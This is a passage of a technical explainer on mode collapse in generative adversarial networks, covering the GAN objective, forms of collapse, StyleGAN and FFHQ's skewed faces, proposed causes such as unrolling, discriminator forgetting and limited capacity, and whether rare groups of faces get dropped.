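# Mode collapse and averaging in generative adversarial networks: homogeneous faces and skewed attributes

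## What is a generative adversarial network, and what counts as a faithful sample?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. A GAN trained on photographs of faces produces faces of people who do not exist. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, which was for several years the leading way to generate images by computer. The generated faces can be less varied than the photographs, and they can contain different proportions of people by gender, skin tone, age or face shape. The mix of faces depends on the training photographs, the training process, and the way someone draws samples from the trained system, and it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

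A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a latent code, which is a list of random numbers, into an image, and different codes give different images. The discriminator takes an image and returns a score, which estimates the probability that the image came from the training data. Training alternates between the two networks. The training program passes a batch of photographs and a batch of generated images through the discriminator and adjusts it to score the photographs higher and the generated images lower. Then it adjusts the generator so that the generated images score higher. The generator never receives a photograph, so it learns about faces only through the discriminator's scores. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each improving because the other does.

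### The objective and its ideal optimum

Write x for a training image, z for a latent code, G(z) for the image that the generator makes from it, and D for the discriminator's score. The two networks pull in opposite directions on a single quantity:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, taken over the training images in the first term and over random codes in the second. The first term is highest when the discriminator scores photographs close to 1, and the second is highest when it scores generated images close to 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum and the generator to decrease it. The generator can change only the second term.

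Hold the generator fixed and ask which discriminator is best. Let p(x) be the density of the training data at x, roughly how common images like x are among the photographs, and let q(x) be the density of the generator's samples there. At each x the score D contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the sum. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b), so the best score is

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

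This is a comparison of frequencies, so the objective depends on the mix of faces as well as their realism. Suppose 4% of the photographs in a face set show members of some minority group, and a generator draws every kind of face flawlessly but shows that group in only 2% of its samples. The best discriminator then scores every minority face at 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02), about 0.67, and every other face at 0.96/(0.96 + 0.98), a little under 0.5. The generator can therefore raise its scores by producing more minority faces, which keep scoring higher than the others until they make up 4% of its samples.

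Now put the best discriminator back into the objective. What remains depends on the generator alone, and it simplifies to

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, that of p from the midpoint m = (p + q)/2 and that of q from m, where each is the average log ratio of the first density to the second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective reaches its minimum, −log 4, only when q = p. At that point the best discriminator scores every image at one half.

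An attribute share is the fraction of images that show a given attribute. If the generator's distribution q equals the training distribution p, every attribute has the same share in the samples as in the training data, whether or not anybody has labelled it. The minority group's share is 4% in both, and the shares also match for glasses, for grey hair, and for minority faces with both. A sample is faithful when it matches the training data in this way, even if the training data doesn't match the population. If the group makes up 15% of the population and 4% of the photographs, an ideal GAN gives it 4%, and the shortfall comes from how the photographs were collected.

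The penalty for getting a group's share wrong is small when the group is small. If a generator leaves out the 4% group and gets everything else right, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.014 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 0.69 for two distributions that don't overlap. Halving the group's share, from 4% to 2%, gives a divergence below 0.002.

Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that training reaches q = p also assumes networks of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that attains its best response at every step, and updates that act on the distribution q itself. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) repeats the last condition for both networks. In practice, training changes the weights of networks of limited size, and in the 2014 experiments the discriminator took only one step for each step of the generator. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that log(1 − D(G(z)))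 is almost flat and gives the generator only weak gradients. Programmers therefore usually train the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point and stronger gradients. A GAN may still come close to q = p, but the theorem does not guarantee that any particular one will.

### Modes, and three ways to miss them

A mode is a region where the training data are dense, such as one kind of face. Handwritten digits have ten obvious modes, one for each digit. The modes in face photographs are less obvious, and *PacGAN* (2017), a paper on a modified discriminator, notes that there is no standard way to divide such data into modes. Researchers mostly use attributes they can label instead. For generated faces, these labels record only perceived attributes, such as perceived race or gender, because an annotator or classifier assigns them from the picture and there is no real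 person who could confirm them.

Mode collapse means that a generator produces less variety than its training data contains. In the 4% example, it can take quite different forms. A faithful generator produces about 400 minority faces in 10,000 samples, and they vary as much as the minority photographs in the training data.

With mode dropping, the 10,000 samples contain few or no minority faces. With intra-mode collapse, all 400 minority faces are present, but they are slight variations on a few faces. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (2021) illustrates the difference with two generators of handwritten digits, one that never produces a certain digit and another that produces all ten but each in only a few styles. Counting labels reveals the first failure but not the second.

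Fixing mode dropping can still leave intra-mode collapse. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained small GANs on separate clusters of points in a plane. A plain GAN missed some clusters. When they added a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's scores from changing too sharply around the training points, the samples spread to the missing clusters but bunched tightly inside each one.

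Lin and colleagues define intra-mode collapse as a generator mapping many distant codes to nearly the same picture. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". *PacGAN* rightly distinguishes this mapping from the samples, which alone determine the mix of faces. A generator that ignored one of its input numbers would map infinitely many codes to each face, yet it could still match the training data exactly.

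The remaining failure is wrong proportions. The generator may produce 200 minority faces where it should produce 400, even if those 200 are varied and realistic. Amplification means that a minority attribute has a smaller share in the samples than in the training data, so the generator has increased the existing imbalance. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a way of scoring generators, builds an extreme case by hand from seven clusters, moving samples step by step out of six of them and into the seventh. The proportions are wrong from the first step, long before any cluster is empty and its mode has been dropped.

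*PacGAN* defines mode collapse by degree. A generator shows (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of images makes up at least a fraction δ of the training data but at most a smaller fraction ε of the samples. Dropping the 4% group is (0, 0.04)-collapse, and halving its share is the milder (0.02, 0.04)-collapse. The reverse, where a set makes up too large a share of the samples, is called mode augmentation. The majority's rise from 96% to 98% is an example.

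The definition can distinguish between generators that have the same overall distance between p and q. Suppose one generator never produces the 4% group, while another makes half of all faces slightly too rarely, so that they form 46% of its samples instead of 50%. Both have a total variation distance (the largest gap in share over any set of images) of 0.04 from the training data, but only the first omits a whole kind of face.

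All these shares are long-run proportions, so about one in sixty batches of 100 faces from even a perfectly faithful generator will contain no minority faces.

### StyleGAN and the photographs behind it

Most studies of GAN faces use StyleGAN, a family of generators from Nvidia. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) described the first of them in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. An eight-layer mapping network turns the random latent code z, a list of 512 numbers, into an intermediate code w of the same length. A synthesis network then draws the image, starting from a small array that is the same for every picture and increasing the resolution from 4 × 4 to 1024 × 1024 over 18 layers. At each layer, w sets the strength of the network's features. The coarse layers control pose, face shape and glasses, while the finest mainly affect colour. Fresh random noise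 at every layer determines where individual hairs and freckles appear.

The codes z follow a fixed distribution, so if the training data contain no long-haired men, the mapping from z to faces has to bend until no code yields one. StyleGAN therefore converts z to w first. The codes w need not follow a fixed distribution, and attributes vary along straighter lines among them. Users can also pull w towards its average, which is called truncation. This improves image quality but reduces variety. Karras and colleagues did not change the loss function, so the ideal for StyleGAN is still q = p.

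The same paper introduced Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the 70,000 photographs used to train the public StyleGAN face models. The researchers collected permissively licensed pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, then used software to align, crop and filter them, producing images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk removed the occasional statue, painting or photo of a photo. The set varies far more in age, ethnicity, background and accessories than CelebA-HQ, an earlier collection of celebrity portraits. But Karras and colleagues describe no step to balance the faces by group, and they write that the set inherits "all the biases of that website". Most of the faces are white.

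For the stimulus set in *Capturing variability in children's faces*, researchers generated 50,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and picked children's portraits by hand until they had 80 to 100 for each of five perceived racial categories, partly to counter the model's bias toward White faces. That bias could have come from the FFHQ training data, from a training process that amplified FFHQ's imbalance, or from truncation, since they kept only 75% of each code's distance from the average. We can't distinguish these causes from the skew in the output alone.

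### Mode collapse and model collapse

Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse, despite the similar name. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for what happens when each new model trains on the previous model's output. Rare kinds of output disappear first. If a certain kind of face makes up less than one in M of a model's output, a training set of M images from that model will contain fewer than one such face on average, so the next model may have none to learn from. After enough generations of models, the output settles on something with very little variation. The paper shows the effect in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

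Model collapse has similar symptoms to mode collapse but a different cause. Mode collapse can happen in a single training run on genuine photographs, while model collapse needs generated data in the training set. FFHQ consists of photographs, so model collapse cannot explain whatever is missing from the public StyleGAN faces.

### Where GANs stand in 2026

General image generation has largely moved to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. They took their modern form in 2020 and soon overtook GANs on quality and diversity, according to the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). Another survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), attributes the change to adversarial training being unstable, prone to mode collapse and hard to extend beyond curated collections of one kind of image. GANs remain much faster, since they make a picture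 in one pass where a diffusion model may need hundreds. But mode collapse persists after a decade of remedies, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it "the central concern with adversarial training".

Research on how people perceive artificial faces has been slower to move on from GANs. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found only nine studies that measured how well people detect photorealistic fake faces, and most of those used GANs, mainly StyleGAN2. Their results may not carry over to newer generators. In some GAN studies, people judged artificial faces to be real more often than photographs, but *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found the opposite for diffusion faces. The faces shown in these experiments are also not always raw samples. *When fakes feel real* generated StyleGAN2 faces without truncation, then selected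 its stimuli by hand from a much larger pool, discarding faces with obvious flaws. Such selection can change the mix of faces, so an experiment's stimuli are a poor guide to attribute shares in the generator's output.

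## Why can training settle on a few kinds of output?

The proof that an ideal GAN reproduces its training data relies on assumptions that real training does not meet. Researchers have attributed mode collapse to different unmet assumptions. In some explanations the generator never converges, while in others it converges to the wrong solution.

### The order of play

The two networks compete over an objective, V(G, D). The proof solves it as a minimax problem, min over G of max over D, which means the generator is fixed first and the discriminator is then optimized against it. A collapsed generator does badly in this order because the best discriminator gives low scores wherever the generator's samples pile up.

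In the opposite order, maximin, the generator minimizes the loss against a fixed discriminator. The generator affects only the term E[log(1 − D(G(z)))], an average over latent codes. This average is lowest when the generator maps every code to the single image that the discriminator scores highest.

If each side can choose freely, the objective's optimal value is −log 4 whichever side moves first, but the solutions differ. A discriminator that moves first does best by scoring every image one half, because the generator would produce only the images that scored higher. Every generator does equally well against that uniform score, including one that makes a single face. Only the minimax order, in which the generator moves first, requires the generator's distribution q to equal the data distribution p.

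GAN training updates the generator and discriminator in small steps, either alternately or simultaneously, and neither procedure enforces the minimax order. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains that the hope is for training to behave like minimax, but it often behaves like maximin. *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (2017) gives the same diagnosis. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each ordinary generator step as a partial collapse towards a single point.

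Their main illustration has nothing to do with pictures. The training data are points in a plane, in eight tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle, with an eighth of the points in each. Each cluster has the bell-shaped distribution called a Gaussian, so this is the "ring of eight Gaussians" that many later papers reuse. The formula for the best discriminator, p/(p + q), shows what should happen on it:

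1. The generator puts all its samples on one cluster, A. There the data have weight 1/8 and the samples have weight 1, so the best score for A is (1/8)/(1/8 + 1), or 1/9. The other seven clusters contain data and no samples, so they score 1.
2. The generator moves everything to one of those seven, say B. Spreading out over all seven would score no better.
3. The discriminator adapts. B now scores 1/9, and A is back at 1.
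4. The generator moves again, and sooner or later it can return to A.

If the samples were spread evenly, the discriminator would score every cluster one half, and the generator would gain nothing by moving them. But the current discriminator never rewards the generator for spreading its samples out rather than piling them up. In the experiment, the samples of a standard GAN circled the ring in this way, on one cluster at a time, and never settled.

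Metz and colleagues then changed the generator's update. Before each generator step, their program simulates K further steps of discriminator training and scores the generator against the resulting discriminator, a method they call unrolling. The generator's gradient now has two parts. The usual part treats the discriminator as fixed. The other passes through the simulated training and measures how the discriminator would respond. If a step piles samples onto one place, the simulated discriminator lowers its score there, which raises the generator's loss before the real discriminator changes. With K = 10, the samples quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

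On the ring, a simple problem, most of the trouble came from a discriminator that lagged behind the generator. When Metz and colleagues switched off the second part of the gradient, so that the generator just played against a better-trained discriminator, training needed the same three unrolled steps to become stable. The second part, which lets the generator anticipate the discriminator's response, mattered only when they held the discriminator back by giving the generator five steps for each discriminator step. Training then needed five unrolled steps with the second part and ten without it.

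Unrolling brought only partial gains on images. One test set stacked three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 combinations. When the discriminator was a quarter the size of the generator, a standard GAN produced about 31 of them on average, and ten unrolled steps raised this to 327. With a half-size discriminator, the figures were 628 and 817. Larger networks produced all 1,000 without unrolling. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), a survey, therefore overstates the result when it says unrolling can prevent mode collapse. Unrolling also did less for continuous variation. When the training digits came in random colours, ten steps brought the mix of colours closer to the data for full-size networks but made no difference for quarter-size ones.

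On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, samples from the standard and unrolled GANs looked equally good, so the lost variety was hard to see. Metz and colleagues searched each generator's latent codes for the closest match to particular training photographs. Of the four generators compared, the one trained with ten unrolling steps gave the closest match for 61% of the photographs, and the standard GAN for under 1%.

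The ring example exaggerates what happens with pictures. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* says that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, with several images sharing a colour scheme or texture, or showing the same dog from different angles.

### Scoring images one at a time

A standard discriminator scores each image on its own, so nothing in the generator's loss pushes two similar images apart. Goodfellow compares the generator's training to reinforcement learning in which each latent code receives its own reward, independent of what the other codes produced. Suppose a batch contains 64 copies of one convincing face. Each copy gets the same high score and the same gradient, so the copies all move in the same direction.

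Scoring images one at a time can't be the whole explanation, because a single image's score can reflect how common that image is. In the earlier example, where a 4% minority group made up only 2% of the samples, the best discriminator scored that group's faces higher than the others without comparing any two faces. Scoring images singly does harm when the discriminator is out of date or too crude to have learned the frequencies. It then worsens the lag described above, because the generator gets no other signal against repetition between discriminator updates.

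There is some direct evidence that letting the discriminator compare images helps. A modification called minibatch features measures how close an image is to others in its batch, so the discriminator can treat near-copies as a sign that an image is generated. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reports that this reduced collapse enough for other defects, such as animals with the wrong number of body parts, to become the most obvious problems. This is weaker evidence than the digit experiment because the tutorial shows sample pictures but does not count modes.

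### Discriminators that forget

On the ring, the generator can return to a cluster that the discriminator had earlier learned to reject. Two groups independently attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it trains on a new task. Each discriminator update uses only photographs and samples from the current generator, so the discriminator is under no pressure to keep recognising samples from earlier versions of the generator.

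Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) measured the forgetting directly in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*. While a GAN learned handwritten digits, they saved sets of 70,000 samples at regular intervals. They then trained one new discriminator on the sets in order, without access to earlier sets. After it trained on each new set, its accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply. They acknowledge that GANs don't normally train to convergence on one frozen set after another, so the size of the drop may not carry over to normal training.

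A generator's return to an old cluster is weaker evidence that the discriminator has forgotten than it seems. Once the generator has left cluster A, the cluster contains data but no samples, so even the best possible discriminator would score it at 1. Forgetting produces errors, such as high scores where there are no data or low scores for real points. *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) reports both. On the ring, the discriminator's scores rose with distance from the current samples, whether or not there were data in that direction. Samples that it had scored as fake at step 3,000 were scored as real at step 3,500, and some of them scored higher than real points on the other side of the ring. Because nearly all the gradients pointed the same way, the samples moved together and could not spread out.

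A generator's output can swing back and forth even in the smallest possible GAN, where the data are a single point at 0 and the generator's output is a single point at θ. When a simple one-layer discriminator is trained on only the real point and the current θ, its best scoring function provably rises steadily from θ through 0 and beyond, so the generated point overshoots the real one and keeps swinging. Adding one old generated point from the other side of 0 to the discriminator's training data made the scores peak at 0 and almost stopped the swinging.

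If forgetting matters, helping the discriminator remember earlier samples should help. Liang and colleagues added a penalty for changing weights that had been important for recognising those samples. On the ring, the average Inception score over ten runs, a rough measure of quality and variety, rose from 2.8 to as much as 7.7, compared with about 7.9 for the real data. For celebrity faces, the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when summary statistics of real and generated images are closer, fell from 12.5 to 10.9. But a cruder penalty, which pulls all the weights towards their past average, scored 7.3 on the ring, so much of the gain may come from slowing the discriminator down. The Fréchet distance reflects both picture quality and variety, so the improvement for faces could be in either.

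Some forms of memory don't help. Metz and colleagues trained the generator against a group of recent discriminators on the ring and saw no visible improvement. When they took the discriminators from points further apart in training, the GAN became less stable, because the generator exploited regions that the old discriminators had never learned to score.

The problem seems milder for faces. Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a convolutional GAN, a type suited to images, on celebrity photographs. Its discriminator forgot less than the simpler networks did, and gave many real faces higher scores than the noisy images close to them. The same design failed on the more varied images of CIFAR-10. They also found that two common techniques reduce forgetting. One is an optimiser that carries momentum from earlier steps, and the other is R1, a gradient penalty that Lin and colleagues used on their small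 GANs and that is also used to train StyleGAN2. The wholesale circling seen on the ring is therefore probably a poor model of how StyleGAN loses variety.

Collapse can also happen without forgetting. When Thanh-Tung and Tran used a weak version of another gradient penalty, their discriminator scored old fakes consistently, but the generated handwritten digits were still somewhat repetitive. The scores peaked narrowly around each training image and were flat between the peaks, so generated images that fell between them received almost no gradient.

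### The choice of divergence

A popular account holds that GANs drop modes because of the quantity they minimise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data distribution p and the generator's distribution q has two directions. The forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages log(p/q) over the training data and becomes infinite if the generator never produces something that the data contain. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages log(q/p) over the generator's samples. It penalises images that resemble nothing in the data, but barely penalises leaving something out. When a single bell curve is fitted to two separate clusters, minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over both, while minimising the reverse KL puts it on one of them.

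The reverse KL enters through the loss that programmers actually use for the generator, which maximises log D(G(z)). If the discriminator is at its best, the gradient of that loss equals the gradient of

KL(q‖p) − 2 · JSD(p, q)

From this, *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), an overview, concludes that the reverse KL dominates and leads the generator to choose a single mode.

In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow argued that the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not explain mode collapse, though he had once believed it explained why GAN images are so sharp. His first objection is that, in experiments, GANs built to minimise an approximation of the forward KL, which should make them cover every mode, still produce only a few modes. Metz and colleagues also report that GANs aimed at the forward KL normally fail to cover the whole distribution.

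His other objection is that the reverse KL doesn't favour few modes as such. It favours as many as the generator can fit. The ring makes this easy to check. Suppose the generator spreads its samples evenly over some of the eight clusters and matches their shape exactly:

| Clusters reached | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
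| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both measures fall each time the generator covers another cluster, so a generator that minimised either one would cover the whole ring. The generator was also large enough, since the same network covered all eight clusters once Metz and colleagues unrolled the discriminator. This case fits well with Goodfellow's conclusion that the fault lies in the training procedure.

The choice of divergence still matters when a generator can't fit everything. Leaving out the 4% group gives a reverse KL of −log 0.96, about 0.04, but an infinite forward KL. A weak penalty doesn't start a collapse, but it does little to reverse one. Goodfellow's experimental objection is also limited, because GANs built for the forward KL only approximate it, with the same imperfect discriminators, so their failure doesn't show what exact minimisation would do.

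### Discriminators of limited size

So far the discriminator has been late or forgetful. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that a fully trained discriminator can also miss a lack of variety, simply because it is finite. If the discriminator has p adjustable weights, training can come within ε of its optimum while the generator produces only about

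m = p · log(p/ε) / ε²

distinct images, up to constants that depend on how steeply the scores and the loss can change.

If a generator produces only m images, drawn at random from the data, and produces each equally often, then any single discriminator chosen before the draw will give them an average score close to its average on all the data, just as a poll of m random voters comes close to the result for the whole electorate. The chance that the two averages differ by more than ε shrinks roughly like e^(−mε²).

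A discriminator picked in advance is easy to fool, but training searches for the one that works best against these particular images, so the argument has to cover all discriminators at once. Rounding the p weights finely enough that the scores hardly change leaves a finite number of different discriminators, roughly e to the power p · log(p/ε). That number times the chance that the m images fail to fool a given discriminator is tiny once m exceeds the figure above. With high probability, therefore, no discriminator of that size can distinguish the m images from the full data by more than ε.

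The ideal measure of the difference between generated images and the data is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For data with a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian, its value for any finite list of images is log 2, the maximum. The m-image generator therefore gets the worst possible score, yet it passes every test that a network with p weights can apply. Showing the discriminator more training photographs doesn't help, because it is limited by its number of weights.

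Arora and colleagues also show that a GAN can be stable while producing only a limited set of images, unlike in the ring example, where the generator always had a better move. In their analysis, if a generator is large enough to combine about m small generators, each of which makes one image, the discriminator can do almost no better than score everything at one half, and neither side gains more than ε by changing. A GAN could therefore stop improving in this state and appear to have succeeded. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training would reach such a state.

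With a million weights and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the constants, the stock holds m ≈ 1.6 billion images. That is far more than the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ, and a generator with 1.6 billion different faces would not count as collapsed. The theorem shows that m images are enough to fool the discriminator. Fewer may also be enough, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

It also explains a lack of variety better than it explains a skewed mix of faces. The m images are drawn at random from the data, so a group that makes up 4% of the photographs makes up close to 4% of the samples. A skewed mix can go undetected for a simpler reason. If the loss uses the raw scores, which lie between 0 and 1, leaving out a 4% group changes any discriminator's average score by at most 0.04. Training can therefore come within 0.04 of its optimum while leaving out the whole group, however large the discriminator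 is.

Arora and Zhang (2017) tested for this effect in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* by training GANs whose discriminators differed only in width, in eight steps from 16 to 128. They estimated how many distinct images each generator could make by searching batches of samples for near-duplicates. The estimate grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off. They call the test crude and say it needs repeating on a larger scale. In the stacked-digit experiments of Metz and colleagues, doubling the relative size of the discriminator likewise raised the number of combinations a standard GAN produced from 31 to 628.

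### Many codes, one picture

The explanations above mostly concern which images the generator produces, while Lin and colleagues look at how it maps codes to images. In a healthy generator, nearby codes give similar but distinct images, and distant codes usually give different ones. In intra-mode collapse, which they also call many-to-one collapse, distant codes give the same image.

Their clearest demonstration uses points spread evenly along a circle, so there are no clusters to drop. Recall reflects how much of the data the samples can reach, while coverage is more sensitive to whether the samples are spread evenly over it. A plain GAN had a recall of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.34. Adding the R1 gradient penalty raised recall to 0.95 but coverage only to 0.37, so the samples reached nearly the whole circle but still bunched on short arcs.

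A second training task acts on the mapping itself. For each generated image in a batch, an extra network has to pick out the latent code that produced it from all the codes in the batch. If many codes give the same picture, the network can only choose among them at random, so its errors push the generator to make the pictures distinguishable. On the circle, this raised coverage to 0.85, with recall at 0.96. On the separate clusters, one cluster stayed empty until the task and the gradient penalty were used together.

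Lin and colleagues attribute the bunching to the fact that the adversarial objective does not specify which code should give which picture. That is true, but it doesn't fully explain the bunching, because the ideal objective does penalise it. When too many codes give one picture, that picture becomes more common among the samples than in the data, and the best discriminator gives it a lower score. The bunching persists because actual discriminators respond much more weakly to uneven density inside a mode than to samples outside the data. Arora and colleagues' theorem makes this explanation plausible, though Lin and colleagues did not test it by varying the discriminator's size.

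On real pictures, the benefit of the pairing task depends on how the GAN is trained. With StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-10, the task raised coverage from 0.64 to 0.73 while recall stayed at 0.42. Lin and colleagues then repeated the comparison with adaptive data augmentation, a standard technique that randomly transforms the images shown to the discriminator. Coverage was 0.780 without the pairing task and 0.784 with it. They think augmentation hides the many-to-one mapping without removing it. Their figures fit a simpler explanation equally well, that a discriminator trained on augmented images already prevents most of the bunching.

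### Collapse without a discriminator

Recent theory suggests that generators can lose variety even without a contest between two networks. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) analyses a simplified diffusion model, which has no discriminator. When trained on handwritten digits, the model produced too little variation within each mode. The paper attributes this to a network design that doesn't suit the data, particularly a learned weight on the direct path from input to output. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) studies continuous normalising flows, which carry random points to the data along smooth paths. In these models, modes merge when training ends in a stable solution whose weights act in only a few independent directions.

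Neither result is about GANs, but there is related evidence for StyleGAN. *One Pass Is Not Enough* keeps the adversarial training of StyleGAN2-ADA (StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation) and changes only the mapping network, which now refines w over repeated passes. On photographs of animal faces, recall rose from 0.507 to 0.565. The original generator's design therefore caused some of its missing variety, and a better discriminator would not necessarily have restored it. The paper's comparison on CIFAR-10 also includes a consistency model, which is trained without a discriminator to make an image in a single step. Its recall was 0.419, compared with 0.467 for StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN.

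## Are rare kinds of face more likely to be dropped?

The causes described so far explain how a generator can lose variety, but few of them determine which faces go missing. A common argument is that rare faces are lost first. *BAGAN* (2018), which proposes a GAN for balancing uneven datasets, argues that a generator rewarded for realism will concentrate on the majority classes and let the minority classes collapse. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020) argues that the discriminator rarely encounters minority images, so the generator gets little feedback on how to make them. Both arguments assume that the generator is penalized little for leaving out a small group.

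### What it costs to leave a group out

Suppose a group has share s of the photographs, and the generator omits it but makes every other kind of face in the right proportions. The data distribution p puts s on the group and 1 − s on the rest, while the generator's distribution q puts 0 and 1. Their midpoint m puts s/2 and 1 − s/2. The two Kullback–Leibler divergences are

KL(p‖m) = s · log 2 + (1 − s) · log[(1 − s)/(1 − s/2)]

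KL(q‖m) = −log(1 − s/2)

and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is half their sum. For s = 0.04, the first is 0.0277 − 0.0198 = 0.0079 and the second is 0.0202, which gives 0.014 nats (units of the natural logarithm). For s = 0.5, they are 0.144 and 0.288, which gives 0.216. The maximum is log 2, or 0.693.

| Share of the omitted group | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Best discriminator's score for the remaining faces |
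|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 |
| 4% | 0.014 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.216 | 0.33 |

The penalty for dropping a small group is about 0.35 times s, the group's share of the data, so the penalty for dropping a 4% group is about a fifteenth of the penalty for dropping half the data.

An ideal discriminator would score any face from the omitted group at 1, whether the group makes up 4% of the photographs or 50%, so the pull back towards the missing faces need not be weak when the divergence is small. The small divergence matters more for the discriminator. If it scores every image one half, learning that the group is missing can improve its objective by twice the divergence, or 0.028 for the 4% group and 0.43 for the 50% group. A discriminator of limited size can probably gain more by learning to spot distorted ears or smeared backgrounds, and until it learns that the group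 is missing, the generator gets no high scores for minority faces.

At the ideal optimum, the generator still produces each group at its share of the training data, so a generator that already makes the 4% group at the right rate would raise its loss by dropping it. A weak penalty makes it possible for the group to be dropped, but something else has to cause it.

### Getting stuck on the majority

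One possible cause is that a generator that starts out producing only the majority gets stuck there. Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, analysed a GAN as a finite set of generated points moving towards a finite set of data points. Suppose the data sit in two spots, one with more data than the other, and all the generated points are on the larger. A generated point moving to the smaller spot has to cross a region without data, where the best discriminator scores it 0, so the loss rises before it can fall. The paper proves that every split of the generated points between the two spots is a local minimum of the loss, and that only the split matching the data is the global minimum.

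Collapse onto the larger spot is harder to escape when the data are split unevenly. If all the generated points left that spot together, the loss would rise by 0.693 minus the loss already caused by omitting the smaller spot. That rise is 0.48 when the spots hold equal shares of the data, 0.56 when the larger holds two thirds, and 0.68 when it holds 96%.

Sun and colleagues then trained small networks on two clusters of points. A standard GAN found both clusters when they had equal amounts of data, but collapsed onto the larger one when that cluster had two thirds of the data. They also trained GANs on handwritten 5s and 7s. With equal numbers of each in the training data, roughly half the samples were of each digit. With five times as many 7s as 5s, the standard GAN produced only 7s.

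The same networks did much better on the same uneven digits with a different loss, which compares the score of each generated image with that of a real one. They produced 13 fives in 64 samples, close to the share in the data, so the imbalance did not cause the collapse on its own. The proof also relies on empty space between the clusters. Faces vary more continuously than 5s and 7s, and a generator can change skin tone or age gradually while still producing realistic faces, so the trap is probably easier to escape with faces.

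### Small groups in small batches

If a group makes up a share s of the training photographs, the chance that a random batch of 64 contains nobody from that group is (1 − s)^64. That is 7% for a 4% group and 53% for a 1% group. The discriminator learns nothing from those batches about what real members of the group look like.

Over a thousand batches, though, the 4% group still appears at its proper rate, making up about 2,560 of the 64,000 photographs. Its absence from some batches matters only if the discriminator forgets what it learned in between. The chance that three batches in a row all lack the 4% group is only about 1 in 2,500, compared with 15% for the 1% group. Thanh-Tung and Tran observed forgetting over hundreds of steps, so gaps this short seem unlikely to wipe out a 4% group. Gaps are a more plausible problem for groups well below 1%.

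Some evidence suggests that the discriminator's scores are less stable for minority images. In *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) repeatedly recorded each training image's score during training and converted it to log[D/(1 − D)], which equals log(p/q) for an ideal discriminator. On a set of digits that were 90% red and 10% green, the variance of this value over training was 0.186 for green digits and 0.077 for red ones. They attribute this to the small number of green examples, which leaves the discriminator's weights poorly determined in the directions that matter for green digits. Unstable scores give the generator inconsistent feedback, but that feedback isn't biased against the group.

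*BAGAN* makes the stronger claim that a minority image shown to the discriminator is most likely a fake. This holds only when minority images make up a larger share of the generator's output than of the training data, as they would if the generator had to produce every class equally often. When the generator makes too few minority faces, one shown to the discriminator is more likely to be a photograph.

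### Training on deliberately uneven data

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested the argument by training GANs on datasets they had deliberately made uneven. These experiments mostly used small generators and simple pictures.

Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019), in *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, started with 5,000 images of each handwritten digit and cut between one and nine of the digits to 5 images each. Three existing GAN designs, two of them intended to prevent collapse, lost more digits as more were cut. But some of these losses would occur even without collapse. When only one digit is cut, it makes up one training image in 9,000, so a faithful generator would miss it in about a third of sets of 10,000 samples. The result is more convincing when nine digits are cut, because each should then appear about ten times in 10,000 samples and a faithful generator would almost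 never miss one.

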